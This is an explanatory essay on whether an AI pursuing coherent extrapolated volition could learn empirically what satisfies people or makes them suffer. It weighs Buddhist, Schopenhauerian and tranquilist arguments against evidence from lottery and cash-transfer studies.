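# Can a superintelligent AI learn what satisfies people, or makes them suffer, only by empirical investigation?

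## What does the question ask, and what is an idealised-preference process?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, meaning a machine far better than any person at reasoning, planning and science. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving such a machine this goal once its builders could reliably give it whatever goal they chose. The machine would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder, which may differ a good deal from what they say they want now. Here, "idealised-preference process" means any scheme of this kind.

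Such a scheme depends on facts about human experience, such as what pleases people, how long the pleasure lasts, and what they come to regret. Some of people's beliefs about these things are surely false. One very old claim is that satisfied desires lead to suffering. If this is true, it undermines most ordinary planning, and a machine that gave people whatever they asked for would be hurting them. A machine meant to correct people's mistakes would need some way of finding that out.

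The claim is usually attributed to Buddhism, in a cruder form than the original. In *Knowledge and Liberation*, Burton (2002) reads the Buddhist criticism of desire as a criticism of craving, a selfish and grasping kind of desire that arises from ignorance about how things are. He suspects that a Buddhist would not object to wanting food when hungry or sleep when tired. Evidence for the narrower claim about craving would therefore not establish the sweeping claim about all satisfied desires.

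### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces his idea with an example about a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that it is in A and asks for box A, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's "decision", and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred nevertheless wants B.

A friend could help Fred by telling him where the diamond is, letting him look inside, handing him B, moving the diamond into A, or even letting him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time. Handing him A and doing nothing more would not help much, and Yudkowsky describes why in four ways. Fred will be disappointed with A and would have been happier with B. He will look back and wish he had picked B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. If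 he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

If Fred goes on to enjoy the diamond, all four descriptions favour B and nobody has to choose among them. Suppose instead (this variation is not Yudkowsky's) that owning the diamond will make Fred miserable, because he will lie awake listening for burglars. Box B still gives him fulfilment, in the sense that the thing he desired comes about, but not felt satisfaction, the pleased or contented state he expected to follow. The description in terms of what Fred wanted still favours B, while the description in terms of his happiness no longer does. What he would choose if he knew the facts depends on which facts he is told. If he is told only where the diamond is, he takes B. If he is also told about the sleepless nights, he might leave both boxes shut, or he might take the diamond anyway.

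The old claim that "satisfied desires lead to suffering" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that getting what one wants leads to suffering, or that feeling content does. A study of people who got what they wanted but felt little would give evidence about the first reading but hardly any about the second.

### What CEV adds

CEV treats everybody as Fred was treated, but it goes well beyond correcting a wrong guess about a box. Yudkowsky defines it, in terms he calls poetic, as our wish under four changed conditions.

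One clause is that we "knew more", as in the example of Fred's boxes. Another is that we "thought faster". Given another week to think, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see a neat way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this clause to cover thinking better as well as faster.

The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" is harder. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has now decided to murder a man called Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky imagines looking into Fred's mind and finding that his real motive is hatred, that he also believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". Real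 people form their wishes among other people, so a model of what they would come to want should not have each of them deciding in isolation.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, reduces the individual part of this to three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding with some increase in self-control. The entry notes a difficulty with the last direction, which is deciding which part of a person should control the others. This difficulty bears on the claim about desire, because when a person learns that craving hurts, part of him may want to be rid of it while another part still craves.

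The word "coherent" limits what the AI may do, rather than predicting that everyone's idealised wishes will agree. Yudkowsky explains in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, that the AI should act only where those wishes cohere and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however idealised, would presumably object to being turned into paperclips by a machine, so the AI should prevent that, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so it should leave the toppings alone. LessWrong also records a looser usage, in which "CEV" means what an idealised version of one person would want. Most of the puzzles about satisfaction and suffering already arise in this single-person case.

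Yudkowsky also offers three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and warns that they are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and no way to predict it better. Muddle is self-contradiction. His example is a person who would not want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

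The banana in the muddle example is nearly a small-scale version of the claim about desire, since the person wants it more when he lacks it and stops wanting it once he has it. If human desires generally worked that way, extrapolation would reveal muddle almost everywhere. Distance matters too. Someone may quickly accept that a promotion he covets will bore him within a year, but he would probably need a good deal of argument, and perhaps practice, before it seemed obvious that satisfying his desires makes him suffer. That puts the claim at medium distance at best, and Yudkowsky wants distance to weaken the case for imposing something on people much faster than it weakens the case for holding back.

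Neither text presents the scheme as ready to use. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap it the following year, and Arbital describes it as far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI.

### What sort of question is it?

To determine Fred's volition, an AI needs a procedure for estimating what he would want from knowledge about him. Yudkowsky calls this procedure "the dynamic". The knowledge might include a complete readout of Fred's brain or an approximate model of his mind, along with whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond.

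A correspondent asked Yudkowsky how anyone could extrapolate what people would think if they knew more, and whether this meant extending trends in past and present human opinion. He answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The AI would predict what a person would believe after an intervention, such as having new knowledge inserted into their mind, sitting and thinking for a year, or growing up for fifty years, without carrying out the intervention. He wanted to set the problem up so that approximating the answer becomes "a question of simple fact", which a machine could tackle by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, adjusting probabilities in the light of evidence.

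This simple fact is about what would happen, since nobody will ever give Fred his fifty years of upgrades. It is more like "this glass would break if you dropped it" than "the diamond is in box B". Science deals with facts like that constantly, but there are many more ways to tell a person something than to drop a glass. Arbital gives the example of a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help him would be to work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences run in a circle, but Arbital concedes that his answer might vary wildly with exactly how this was explained. If it does, there is no single fact about what an informed version of him wants until somebody specifies how he is informed, and more data about him will not supply that specification.

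Arbital classes the general problem slightly differently, as partly logical and partly empirical. On its account, somebody who asks "What is right?" is asking, roughly, what he would want if he knew every fact, had weighed every argument, and understood and governed himself perfectly. A companion entry, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, compares this to counting apples on a table. The number of apples depends on a rule for counting, which belongs to logic, and on the state of the table, which somebody has to look at. Rightness would be the output of a far more complicated rule, applied to a far more complicated input that includes the speaker's state of mind. Since nobody knows their own state of mind a priori (by reasoning from concepts, without observation), nobody can work out their extrapolated volition just by pondering the word "right". Lack of computing power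 is a further obstacle.

This result is fairly strong, though it follows from a definition. It looks secure for anyone who accepts the CEV framework, because a machine with unlimited powers of deduction but no information about Fred would not even know that he likes diamonds. A philosopher who denies that idealised wants determine what is right, or what is good for a person, can ignore it.

Arbital has an analogy for how people who disagree about the answer could still agree on such a procedure. Two scientists dispute the mass of the electron. Millikan puts it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and Nannikan at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴, a million times smaller. Neither will let the other program his figure into an AI, and a compromise at 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither. They could still agree to give the machine the rules of probability and a preference for simpler hypotheses, and let it work out the mass itself.

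The analogy shows that people can agree on a method before they agree on results. It also relies on observation more than it first appears to, because probability theory can't yield the electron's mass without measurements. The analogy is imperfect because the two scientists are trying to find the same number. Arbital grants that different people may not embody the same implicit moral question, in which case their extrapolated volitions could differ without anyone having made a mistake. It also grants that a method is easier to agree on before the machine has produced its answer.

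A recent version of the idea appears in Anthropic's 2026 document setting out the values it hopes its Claude models will have. If there is a true universal ethics, the company wants Claude to be good by that standard. If there is none, it falls back on a "basin of consensus" that might emerge from the growth and extrapolation of humanity's moral traditions, in a form people would endorse. The document likens ethics to open empirical questions in physics or unresolved problems in mathematics. Which comparison fits better matters a lot here, because physics needs experiments and mathematics mostly does not.

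### Three questions and four ways of answering them

"Can an AI learn what satisfies people, or makes them suffer, only by empirical investigation?" combines three questions. The causal question is what produces which feelings, such as whether Fred will enjoy the diamond, whether people feel better or worse after getting what they want, and whether craving is what makes people suffer. The preference question is what people would want if they knew the answer to the causal question. The welfare question is whether getting what they would then want would be good for them.

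Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the next. Fred might learn all about the sleepless nights and still want the diamond because he promised it to his daughter. Arbital gives the example of a vegetarian who might find pepperoni the tastiest topping, though serving it to him would still be a poor way of helping him. But for the man whose topping preferences are circular, Arbital considers it one reasonable option to measure how much he would enjoy each pizza and offer him the most enjoyable. Facts about feelings therefore carry some weight in an idealised-preference process, but the person's informed wishes can overrule them.

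The welfare question depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers mostly defend three kinds of answer. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. In full-information versions of this theory, which CEV resembles, what matters is what he would want if he were fully informed. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them. Their lists tend to overlap with William Frankena's catalogue of ends in themselves, cited by Arbital, which includes life, health, strength and pleasure.

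If Fred gets the diamond that ruins his sleep, the theories differ on how to judge whether it is good for him. The hedonist counts it as bad for him. The desire theorist has to ask whether Fred wants the diamond more than a quiet night, and whether he would still want it if he knew it would ruin his sleep. The objective-list theorist counts his misery against the diamond, but allows that something else on the list might outweigh it. A perfect record of Fred's moods would not settle the disagreement, because none of the three disputes how he feels.

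A machine might try to find out what satisfies people or makes them suffer in several ways. It might reason from the meanings of words like "desire" and "suffering". It might study existing records, such as diaries, surveys, medical files, purchase histories and brain scans. It might run new experiments, for instance by giving some people what they want, withholding it from others, and tracking both groups for years. Or it might have the experience in question, or simulate somebody having it. "Empirical investigation" covers both the records and the experiments, so a machine that never ran an experiment could still learn everything it knew about people from observation.

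Simulation is hard to classify as empirical or non-empirical. Running one is pure calculation, but a model of Fred in particular has to draw on observations of Fred. Simulation also raises a moral problem. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2004 that a simulation detailed enough to predict a person might itself be a person. He thought that ruling out such simulations could limit how accurately the machine predicts individuals, and might even bias its results. Predictions about humanity as a whole could be more accurate. He imagined an approximate extrapolation that assigned a 99 per cent probability to between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing with some proposition if perfectly extrapolated.

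## Could reasoning alone show that satisfied desires lead to suffering?

If reasoning alone could show that satisfied desires lead to suffering, a machine could know this without observing anyone. Several thinkers have offered arguments that look like such proofs, moving from what desire is to how people feel. Testing these arguments requires separating their conceptual steps from their causal ones. A conceptual step follows from what a word means, as "she does not have it yet" follows from "she is still waiting for it". A causal step depends on one thing causing another, and there could be minds for which it is false.

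### Craving in the Buddhist texts

The Buddhist version comes from the second of the four "noble truths", the Buddha's central teachings. Webster (2005), in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, summarises it as the claim that craving (*taṇhā* in Pali) is the basis of suffering (*dukkha*). *Dukkha* is broader than the English word, and Buddhist writers commonly divide it into ordinary pain, the distress of seeing pleasant things change, and the general unsatisfactoriness of whatever depends on conditions.

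The second kind, distress at change, is the most relevant to satisfied desires, and a simple argument connects the two. Everything a person can get is impermanent. To crave something is to cling to it as though it could last. So a person who gets what he craves will sooner or later lose it, and the loss will hurt.

The evidence for the premise about impermanence is very strong, but it comes from observation, since nothing in the meaning of "house" or "friend" implies that houses fall down and friends die. The premise about clinging is a definition. The last step, that losing what one clings to hurts, is nearly true by definition if "clinging" just means being disposed to be hurt by the loss. But then we have to find out who clings, and to what. A family can enjoy a week at the seaside, knowing that it ends on Sunday, and go home in a good mood. The argument applies only to people who cling,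 so it gives this family no reason to expect suffering.

The early Buddhist texts fit badly with the slogan that satisfied desires lead to suffering. The essay *The Desire for Awakening* collects passages from the early canon in which the Buddha lists "not getting what is wanted" among the forms of suffering. His example of such an unsatisfied desire is the wish not to age, fall ill or die, which nobody can achieve by wishing. In another passage, a brahman, a member of the priestly class, tells the Buddha's disciple Ānanda that nobody could ever abandon desire by means of desire. Ānanda asks him whether he had wanted to come to the park where they were talking, and whether that desire was gone now that he had arrived. The brahman agrees that it was, and the passage mentions no suffering as a result.

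Modern philosophers had much the same argument in the journal *Philosophy East & West*, as Webster recounts. A. L. Herman began by arguing that anyone who desires to stop desiring has only swapped one desire for another. Wayne Alt replied that satisfying a desire eliminates it, so the desire to stop desiring would disappear once it was satisfied. Alt's premise has exceptions, although it sounds like a truth of logic. For example, a woman can still want to be married to her husband while she is married to him. John Visvader objected that a "desiring mind" might survive the removal of any number of particular desires, which is a claim about psychology. Webster thinks the whole debate oversimplified desire by failing to distinguish its types.

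### Schopenhauer's pendulum

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer came closer to a deductive proof. He argued that all willing comes from a lack, and therefore from pain, and that satisfying a desire ends the pain only briefly. Then a new desire takes over or, if none does, boredom sets in, which he thought was just as hard to bear.

The claim that people desire only what they lack is about as conceptual as a claim can be, although a happily married woman seems to desire the marriage she already has (perhaps what she lacks is the years to come). The inference from lack to pain is much weaker. Schopenhauer makes it partly by definition, since he calls the hindering of any striving "suffering" and its success "satisfaction". He even applies these words to gravity and to plants. But he also holds that plants have no sensibility and so feel no pain. If a plant can strive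 against an obstacle without hurting, then striving against an obstacle isn't the same thing as hurting, and the pain must come from something about animals and their nervous systems, which is a matter for biology.

Pleasures that meet no prior lack are also a problem for Schopenhauer's argument. Suppose a woman walking home hears someone practising the piano and stops to listen, though she had no wish for music a minute earlier. A defender of Schopenhauer could answer that she was slightly bored without noticing it, but this is a guess about her state of mind and could be wrong. Schopenhauer himself made an exception for the enjoyment of beauty, which he considered free of willing, though he thought few people were capable of it, and only briefly.

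The claim about boredom is causal, and Schopenhauer supported it with observations. He pointed to the penitentiary in Philadelphia, where solitary confinement and idleness had driven some prisoners to suicide, and to the card games of people with nothing to do. The suicides are good evidence that boredom can be terrible, but they give little support to the claim that satisfaction causes it, because a man alone in a cell has had very few of his desires satisfied. Schopenhauer also allowed that the happiest life is one in which wish and satisfaction follow each other neither too quickly nor too slowly, and we can hardly work out by logic alone how quickly is too quickly.

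### Tranquilism and the nature of craving

A more recent argument, Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017), tries to avoid such gaps by defining its terms more carefully. It draws on Buddhism and the Greek philosopher Epicurus to propose a theory of which experiences are good or bad for the person having them. Gloor defines a craving as a conscious need to change something about one's present experience. He holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving. In his view, pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but more pleasure does not improve a moment that is already free of them.

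Gloor concludes that a craving is always dissatisfied while it exists, because it is by definition a need for the current experience to be different. He imagines himself at work, longing to be at the beach. A minute later he is deep in an enjoyable conversation with a colleague and has forgotten the beach. The longing was bad for him while it lasted, and neither the conversation nor suddenly being moved to the beach could have made that earlier moment better.

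This conceptual reasoning is sound, but it doesn't prove the old claim that satisfied desires lead to suffering. It concerns a person's state while a craving lasts, whereas the claim concerns what happens after a desire is satisfied. In Gloor's account, the end of a craving usually brings relief, whether the person got what he craved, found a distraction or fell asleep.

Gloor needs causal claims to get from there to a gloomy view of ordinary life. He claims that people adapt quickly to whatever gives them pleasure, and that their impulses make them feel that things need to improve even when things are going reasonably well. He also claims that the impulsive pursuit of pleasure always runs on craving, so that suffering is what moves people when they act on impulse. He distinguishes these impulses from "reflection-based" desires, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's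 goals, which need not involve any craving. How much human desire involves suffering therefore depends on how much of it is impulsive, and the definitions don't settle that.

Readers of an earlier draft gave Gloor a counterexample. Someone planning a holiday wants something she doesn't have but is enjoying herself. He replies that she isn't craving, because she already feels good and has no need to change how she feels. Similarly, he argues that even a depressed person who is too apathetic to try to change anything must urgently want to feel different, since otherwise nobody would describe the feeling as bad.

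Both replies preserve the link between craving and suffering by making it true by definition. But then we can't learn from "craving is suffering" how many of a person's wants resemble the holiday-maker's and how many resemble a smoker's need for a cigarette. Gloor grants that his disagreement with hedonists might turn out to be about introspection, about empirical predictions, or only about how to interpret facts that both sides accept. He also suspects that people who often feel this pleasant kind of anticipation will find tranquilism less convincing.

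Besides its claims about words and causes, the theory makes a claim about value. Gloor asks the reader to imagine lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning and learning that the most intense pleasure of their life is available after a minute's walk in the cold. It would last two hours, and they would remember none of it. Gloor considers it perfectly acceptable to stay in bed, while a hedonist thinks that the person who stays is missing something good. Gloor and the hedonist could disagree about this even if they agreed about every feeling involved.

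The writer Kaj Sotala has proposed a possible explanation of how craving differs from other motivation in the brain. He starts from the theory that brains perceive by settling on whichever hypothesis best fits their incoming signals. If one eye sees a picture of Isaac Newton and the other a house, for example, people report that their experience flips between the two. In his account, a craving adds a false prediction to this process. When someone has a sore muscle, its signals indicate pain, while the craving supplies the prediction "I am not in pain". He suggests that people feel this clash as suffering. Other motivation involves no such false prediction. A person can find the thought of the dentist unpleasant, take that into account, and go anyway because the treatment is worth it.

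One reader objected that flipping between Newton and the house doesn't hurt, and Sotala agreed that this counts against the model as he had described it. Another suggested that craving differs from other motivation only in strength, and Sotala accepted that this was possible. His best evidence is introspective. During an icy shower, he once found that the cold felt as sharp as ever but he had lost the urge to escape it. That experience may be a real clue, but it is an observation, and only observation could show whether the brain has a separate system for craving.

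### What a small model can deduce

Deduction still has something to offer once somebody supplies assumptions about how minds work. A toy model, meant only as an illustration, makes this clear. Suppose that a person's felt satisfaction in each period is the outcome minus what he expected:

s = outcome − expectation

Suppose also that his expectation moves halfway to the latest outcome before the next period begins. His outcome and expectation both start at zero. He gains 10, keeps it for four periods, and then loses it. The last column shows a second person who has the same outcomes but whose expectation never changes.

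| Period | Outcome | Expectation | Felt satisfaction | Felt satisfaction if expectation stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.375 | −9.375 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.688 | −4.688 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.344 | −2.344 | 0 |

The first person's four good periods add up to 18.75, and the bad ones, continued indefinitely, add up to −18.75, so the total is zero. In each period the expectation moves by half of s, so total satisfaction over any stretch of time is twice the net change in expectation. A machine could therefore prove, without observing anyone, that good and bad feelings cancel whenever expectations end up where they began, whatever happened in between.

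Even here, satisfied desires do not lead to suffering. The first person suffers only when he loses his gain. If he keeps it for ever, his satisfaction shrinks towards zero but never turns negative, and it totals 20. If his outcome instead rises by 10 in every period, his satisfaction climbs towards 20 per period and never falls.

Small changes to the assumptions change the conclusion. For the second person, the gain adds 40 over the four periods, and losing it only takes him back to zero. Suppose instead that expectations rise by half the gap but fall by only a quarter of it. Then the gain adds 18.75 but its loss subtracts 37.5 in total, so the person would have been better off never getting what he wanted. The model therefore shows only what would follow if minds worked in a particular way. Finding out which version comes closest to real people, if any does, requires data on what happens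 to them after they get what they want.

### Deriving adaptation from evolution

The argument would be stronger if adaptation could be derived from something more basic instead of assumed. The economists Rayo and Becker attempted this in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that evolution gave people for comparing possible actions, and argue that a good instrument of this kind has to keep readjusting.

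In their 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker consider a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She chooses the route she expects to make her happiest. The route and some luck determine how much fruit she finds, and the amount of fruit determines her happiness. Choosing is difficult because her happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and she cannot tell two routes apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount. Rayo and Becker ask which way of converting fruit into happiness would lead her to collect the most fruit.

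The best design maximizes the difference in expected happiness between the best route and a slightly worse one. It therefore gives maximum happiness for every harvest that the best route is more likely to produce than the worse one, and minimum happiness for every other harvest. Under the paper's assumptions about luck, a single threshold separates these two sets of harvests, so the ideal happiness function is a step, with the minimum below the threshold and the maximum above it.

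An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold has to move. Suppose the best route in a rich valley yields 30 pieces of fruit on average and a mediocre one 25, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. If the forager has just arrived from a poor valley and her threshold is still 10, both routes will make her happy almost every time, so she has no reason to prefer either. With a threshold of 30, the best route makes her happy half the time and the mediocre one about one time in twenty, so she can easily tell which is better. She now needs three times as much fruit to be happy, and she is no happier than she was with a well-placed threshold in the poor valley.

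For the threshold to follow the available opportunities, it has to depend on whatever information there is about them, including the forager's own past harvests and those of her neighbours. This dependence produces both habituation and envy. Rayo and Becker also derive the less familiar prediction that people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own, so a permanent improvement next door hurts less over time. In this theory, happiness fluctuates but keeps returning to its long-term average.

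The derivation is mathematical, but most of its inputs are facts about the world. One is that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, which Rayo and Becker connect to the brain's finite number of neurons. Another is that people have a limited ability to tell similar options apart. Here they cite an experiment in which people compared two weights and came closer to guessing as the weights became more alike. The result depends on both limits. If the forager could detect any difference, however small, every happiness function that rose with the harvest would guide her equally well, and hers would never need to adjust. If happiness had no limits, evolution could have made her happiness function steep enough for her to notice every difference.

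Rayo and Becker also assume that evolution had time to reach the best design, and that past harvests carry information about present opportunities. They say their theory applies only to the extent that people today still have the adaptations of their hunter-gatherer ancestors. A machine could not learn whether any of this is true by thinking about the word "happiness".

### How far the armchair reaches

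The strongest case for knowing this by reasoning alone would build on this kind of design argument and make as few empirical assumptions as possible. Any physical mind is finite, so its feelings have limited range and precision. A mind that has to keep making choices in a changing world also needs to register differences between its current options. A creature that stayed completely content after its first meal would never look for a second. So lasting satisfaction seems impossible for any finite creature that has to keep acting, wherever it evolved. Similarly, an engineer could predict, without building one, that a short thermometer covering every temperature in the universe would be useless for checking a fever.

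The argument gives some reason to doubt that one great success could leave a person permanently at the top of the scale. But it doesn't show that fading satisfaction turns into suffering, because it doesn't determine how bad the bottom of the human scale feels. Rayo and Becker set the limits of happiness at 0 and 1 for convenience, and their result doesn't depend on where the limits lie. The forager would choose the same routes whether her worst possible feeling were agony, indifference or mild pleasure, because she is guided by the differences between her feelings. A creature could therefore forage just as well if even its worst feeling were above the point where suffering begins.

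Minds could also differ in what motivates them. The creature that is pleased about its first meal might look for a second because it gets hungry again, while still being pleased about the first. An unfelt signal could serve the function that Rayo and Becker assign to happiness. Gloor himself finds it plausible that a person could be motivated entirely by the pleasant anticipation of good things. Unless one of these minds contains a hidden contradiction, reasoning alone cannot show which kind people have.

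Reasoning can, however, help an investigator decide what to look for. In the toy model, much depends on whether expectations fall as readily as they rise, which few people would think to ask if they had only the slogan. Gloor's definitions suggest asking people who want something whether they need their present experience to change, as well as how strongly they want it.

Buddhist traditions present the claim about craving as something for people to verify by watching their own minds, not as a theorem. In the passages that *The Desire for Awakening* collects, the Buddha finds his path by trial and error, giving up a practice when it fails to take him all the way to the goal. He teaches his young son Rāhula to examine each action before, during and after doing it, to make sure it causes no harm. He also compares spiritual practice to milking a cow, where someone who twists the horn instead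 of pulling the udder gets no milk, however much they want it. A meditator who reports that craving hurts is therefore giving evidence from observation, though only of a single mind. Whether seeing that craving hurts would also end the craving is a further question.

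## What happens to people who get what they want?

To test the claim that satisfied desires lead to suffering, we have to split it into predictions about what people feel and when. The weakest is that a person who gets what he wants feels better at first, but the improvement then shrinks. A stronger prediction is that the improvement disappears, and he ends up feeling as he would have felt without the thing. The strongest, and the only one that matches the claim, is that he ends up feeling worse than he would have felt without it. The Buddhist claim about craving implies a separate prediction, that people who crave less suffer less, whether or not they get what they want.

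All of these are comparisons, because people's moods also change with age, the season and the news. To learn how winning affected someone, researchers have to compare him with similar people who didn't win. In the best studies, chance determines who gets what.

Complete fading also leaves most people fairly content, because their usual level of satisfaction is well above the middle of the scale. In the Swedish study described below, lottery players rated their satisfaction with life at 7.2 out of 10 on average. People often describe complete fading as a return to neutral, which makes it sound worse than it is.

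Most of the good evidence is about money. Few people want money for its own sake, but nearly everyone wants some, and researchers can hand it out at random, which they can't do with spouses or careers.

### Lottery winners

The best-known study is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 big winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners were no happier than the others, and they took less pleasure in everyday events. Brickman and colleagues had expected this because they thought the thrill of winning would make ordinary pleasures seem dull, and winners would get used to the new pleasures the money bought. Psychologists call this second process hedonic adaptation, and the study became its standard illustration.

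However, 22 winners are too few to show much. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the old result into an effect of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) For the average prize of about $1.18 million, the data are compatible with winners being anywhere from 0.4 SD less happy than the comparison group to 0.7 SD happier, which would be a very large gain. So the old study gives hardly any reason to think that winning makes no difference.

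In 2016, Lindqvist and colleagues ran a much larger study, surveying 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. In one lottery, people with a winning scratch card go on a daily television show, where a second draw decides how much they get. The economists compared players who had entered this second draw on the same terms but won different amounts. In another lottery, they compared each big winner with up to four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. The survey invitation didn't mention lotteries, and the economists published their analysis plan before they received any answers.

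Each $100,000 of prize money raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. This effect is small, but a $500,000 prize would add about a third of a point if the effect grows in proportion. The effects on happiness (0.016 SD) and on an index of recent good and bad feelings (0.013 SD) were not clearly different from zero. Winners therefore rated their lives as better but did not clearly feel better from day to day. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from winners being more satisfied with their finances.

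This gap matters for the distinction between fulfilment and felt satisfaction. Someone who says his life is going well may partly be reporting that he has what he wanted. The questions about recent feelings come closer to measuring whether he enjoys it.

The gains showed little sign of fading. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect per $100,000 was 0.058 SD for life satisfaction and 0.038 SD for happiness, if anything larger than in the whole sample. Only the gain in satisfaction with finances seemed to shrink with time. Lindqvist and colleagues warn that people who won in different years may differ in other ways. Nobody answered the survey within five years of winning, so it would have missed a burst of delight that faded in the first year.

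The Swedish results suggest that winning the lottery does not make people miserable. If large prizes ruined some lives while improving others, more winners would be at the bottom of the life-satisfaction scale, but the effect there was close to zero. Earlier work on the same lotteries also found that winners typically did not squander the money. They spent it slowly, often bought low-risk bonds, and cut their working hours only modestly.

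Other lottery studies that have reported far larger benefits deserve little weight. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that one earlier Swedish study had about a 6.5 per cent chance of detecting a realistic effect on mental health. When a study that weak does detect an effect, it exaggerates its size nearly sevenfold on average.

### Cash with no strings attached

Cash experiments can follow people from the first payment, a period the Swedish survey missed. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, used money from anonymous donors to give $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries. Bendix, in *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*, reports that recipients had to spend it all within three months, and that 100 people who got nothing answered the same questions. The recipients were still happier after six months, three months after the spending deadline.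 Households earning up to $123,000 a year benefited.

People may take longer than six months to adapt fully. Two unusually similar recent trials paid adults aged 21 to 40 every month for three years, but their results were very different.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) analyses the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study in the United States. From November 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, about 40 per cent of their household income, while 2,000 others received $50. In the first year, the people who received $1,000 reported less mental distress and almost 0.1 standard deviations less stress. In the second year there was no significant difference. By the third year, Miller and colleagues could rule out even a very small improvement in stress, and their estimate was of a slight increase. Life satisfaction also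 rose in the first year and then fell back.

Recipients may well have got used to their good fortune, but that would not explain why they also lost their advantage in affording food, which was large in the first year and gone by the end of the trial. Someone who gets used to having enough to eat may stop being glad of it, but she does not go hungry again as a result. Either the recipients' circumstances or the way they reported them must have changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients took on higher rents and debt payments, that relatives pressed them to share, and that they began to worry about the money ending. The first year also coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when extra cash may have helped more than usual.

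In the German trial, 107 people living alone on below-average incomes received 1,200 euros a month, and 1,580 similar people did not. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that general life satisfaction rose by 0.35 SD and mental health by 0.31 SD, and that these gains held roughly steady for the three years. But satisfaction with income was 0.68 SD higher than in the comparison group after six months and only 0.35 SD higher at the end, although the payments had stayed the same. This decline is about the clearest sign of adaptation in these studies, though rising prices had also made 1,200 euros worth less.

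When the payments stopped, the German recipients lost a large part of their income overnight. Yet in an update of March 2026, Bohmann and colleagues report that a combined index of mental health and wellbeing, which had been 0.38 SD higher than the comparison group's during the payments, was still 0.33 SD higher six months after they ended and 0.36 SD higher after eighteen. Satisfaction with income was no longer reliably higher, but it hadn't dropped below the comparison group's either. In the toy model of the previous section, by contrast, a person whose expectations have risen to meet his gains feels awful when he loses them.

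Recipients had saved about a third of the money, which would have softened the loss. They also slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Bohmann and colleagues think such changes may have become self-sustaining. If so, the money mattered mainly for what people did with it, and they adapted to the income but kept benefiting from the extra sleep and time with friends.

This result calls for caution. The group receiving money was small, and its gain in general life satisfaction was more than nine times what Lindqvist and colleagues found for a $100,000 prize, even though the German payments totaled about 43,000 euros. The Swedish survey came years after the win, which may account for part of the difference. Participants also knew what the trial was about, and more than two million people had applied, so those who missed out might have been disappointed. But life satisfaction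 in the comparison group fell by only 0.08 SD. Even if disappointment caused the whole drop, it would explain less than a quarter of the gap between the groups.

Bohmann and colleagues offer several explanations for the contrast with America. The American households had three members on average, so the money had to support more people and recipients had less control over it. Germany also has broader health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are plausible, but the trials were not designed to test them against each other.

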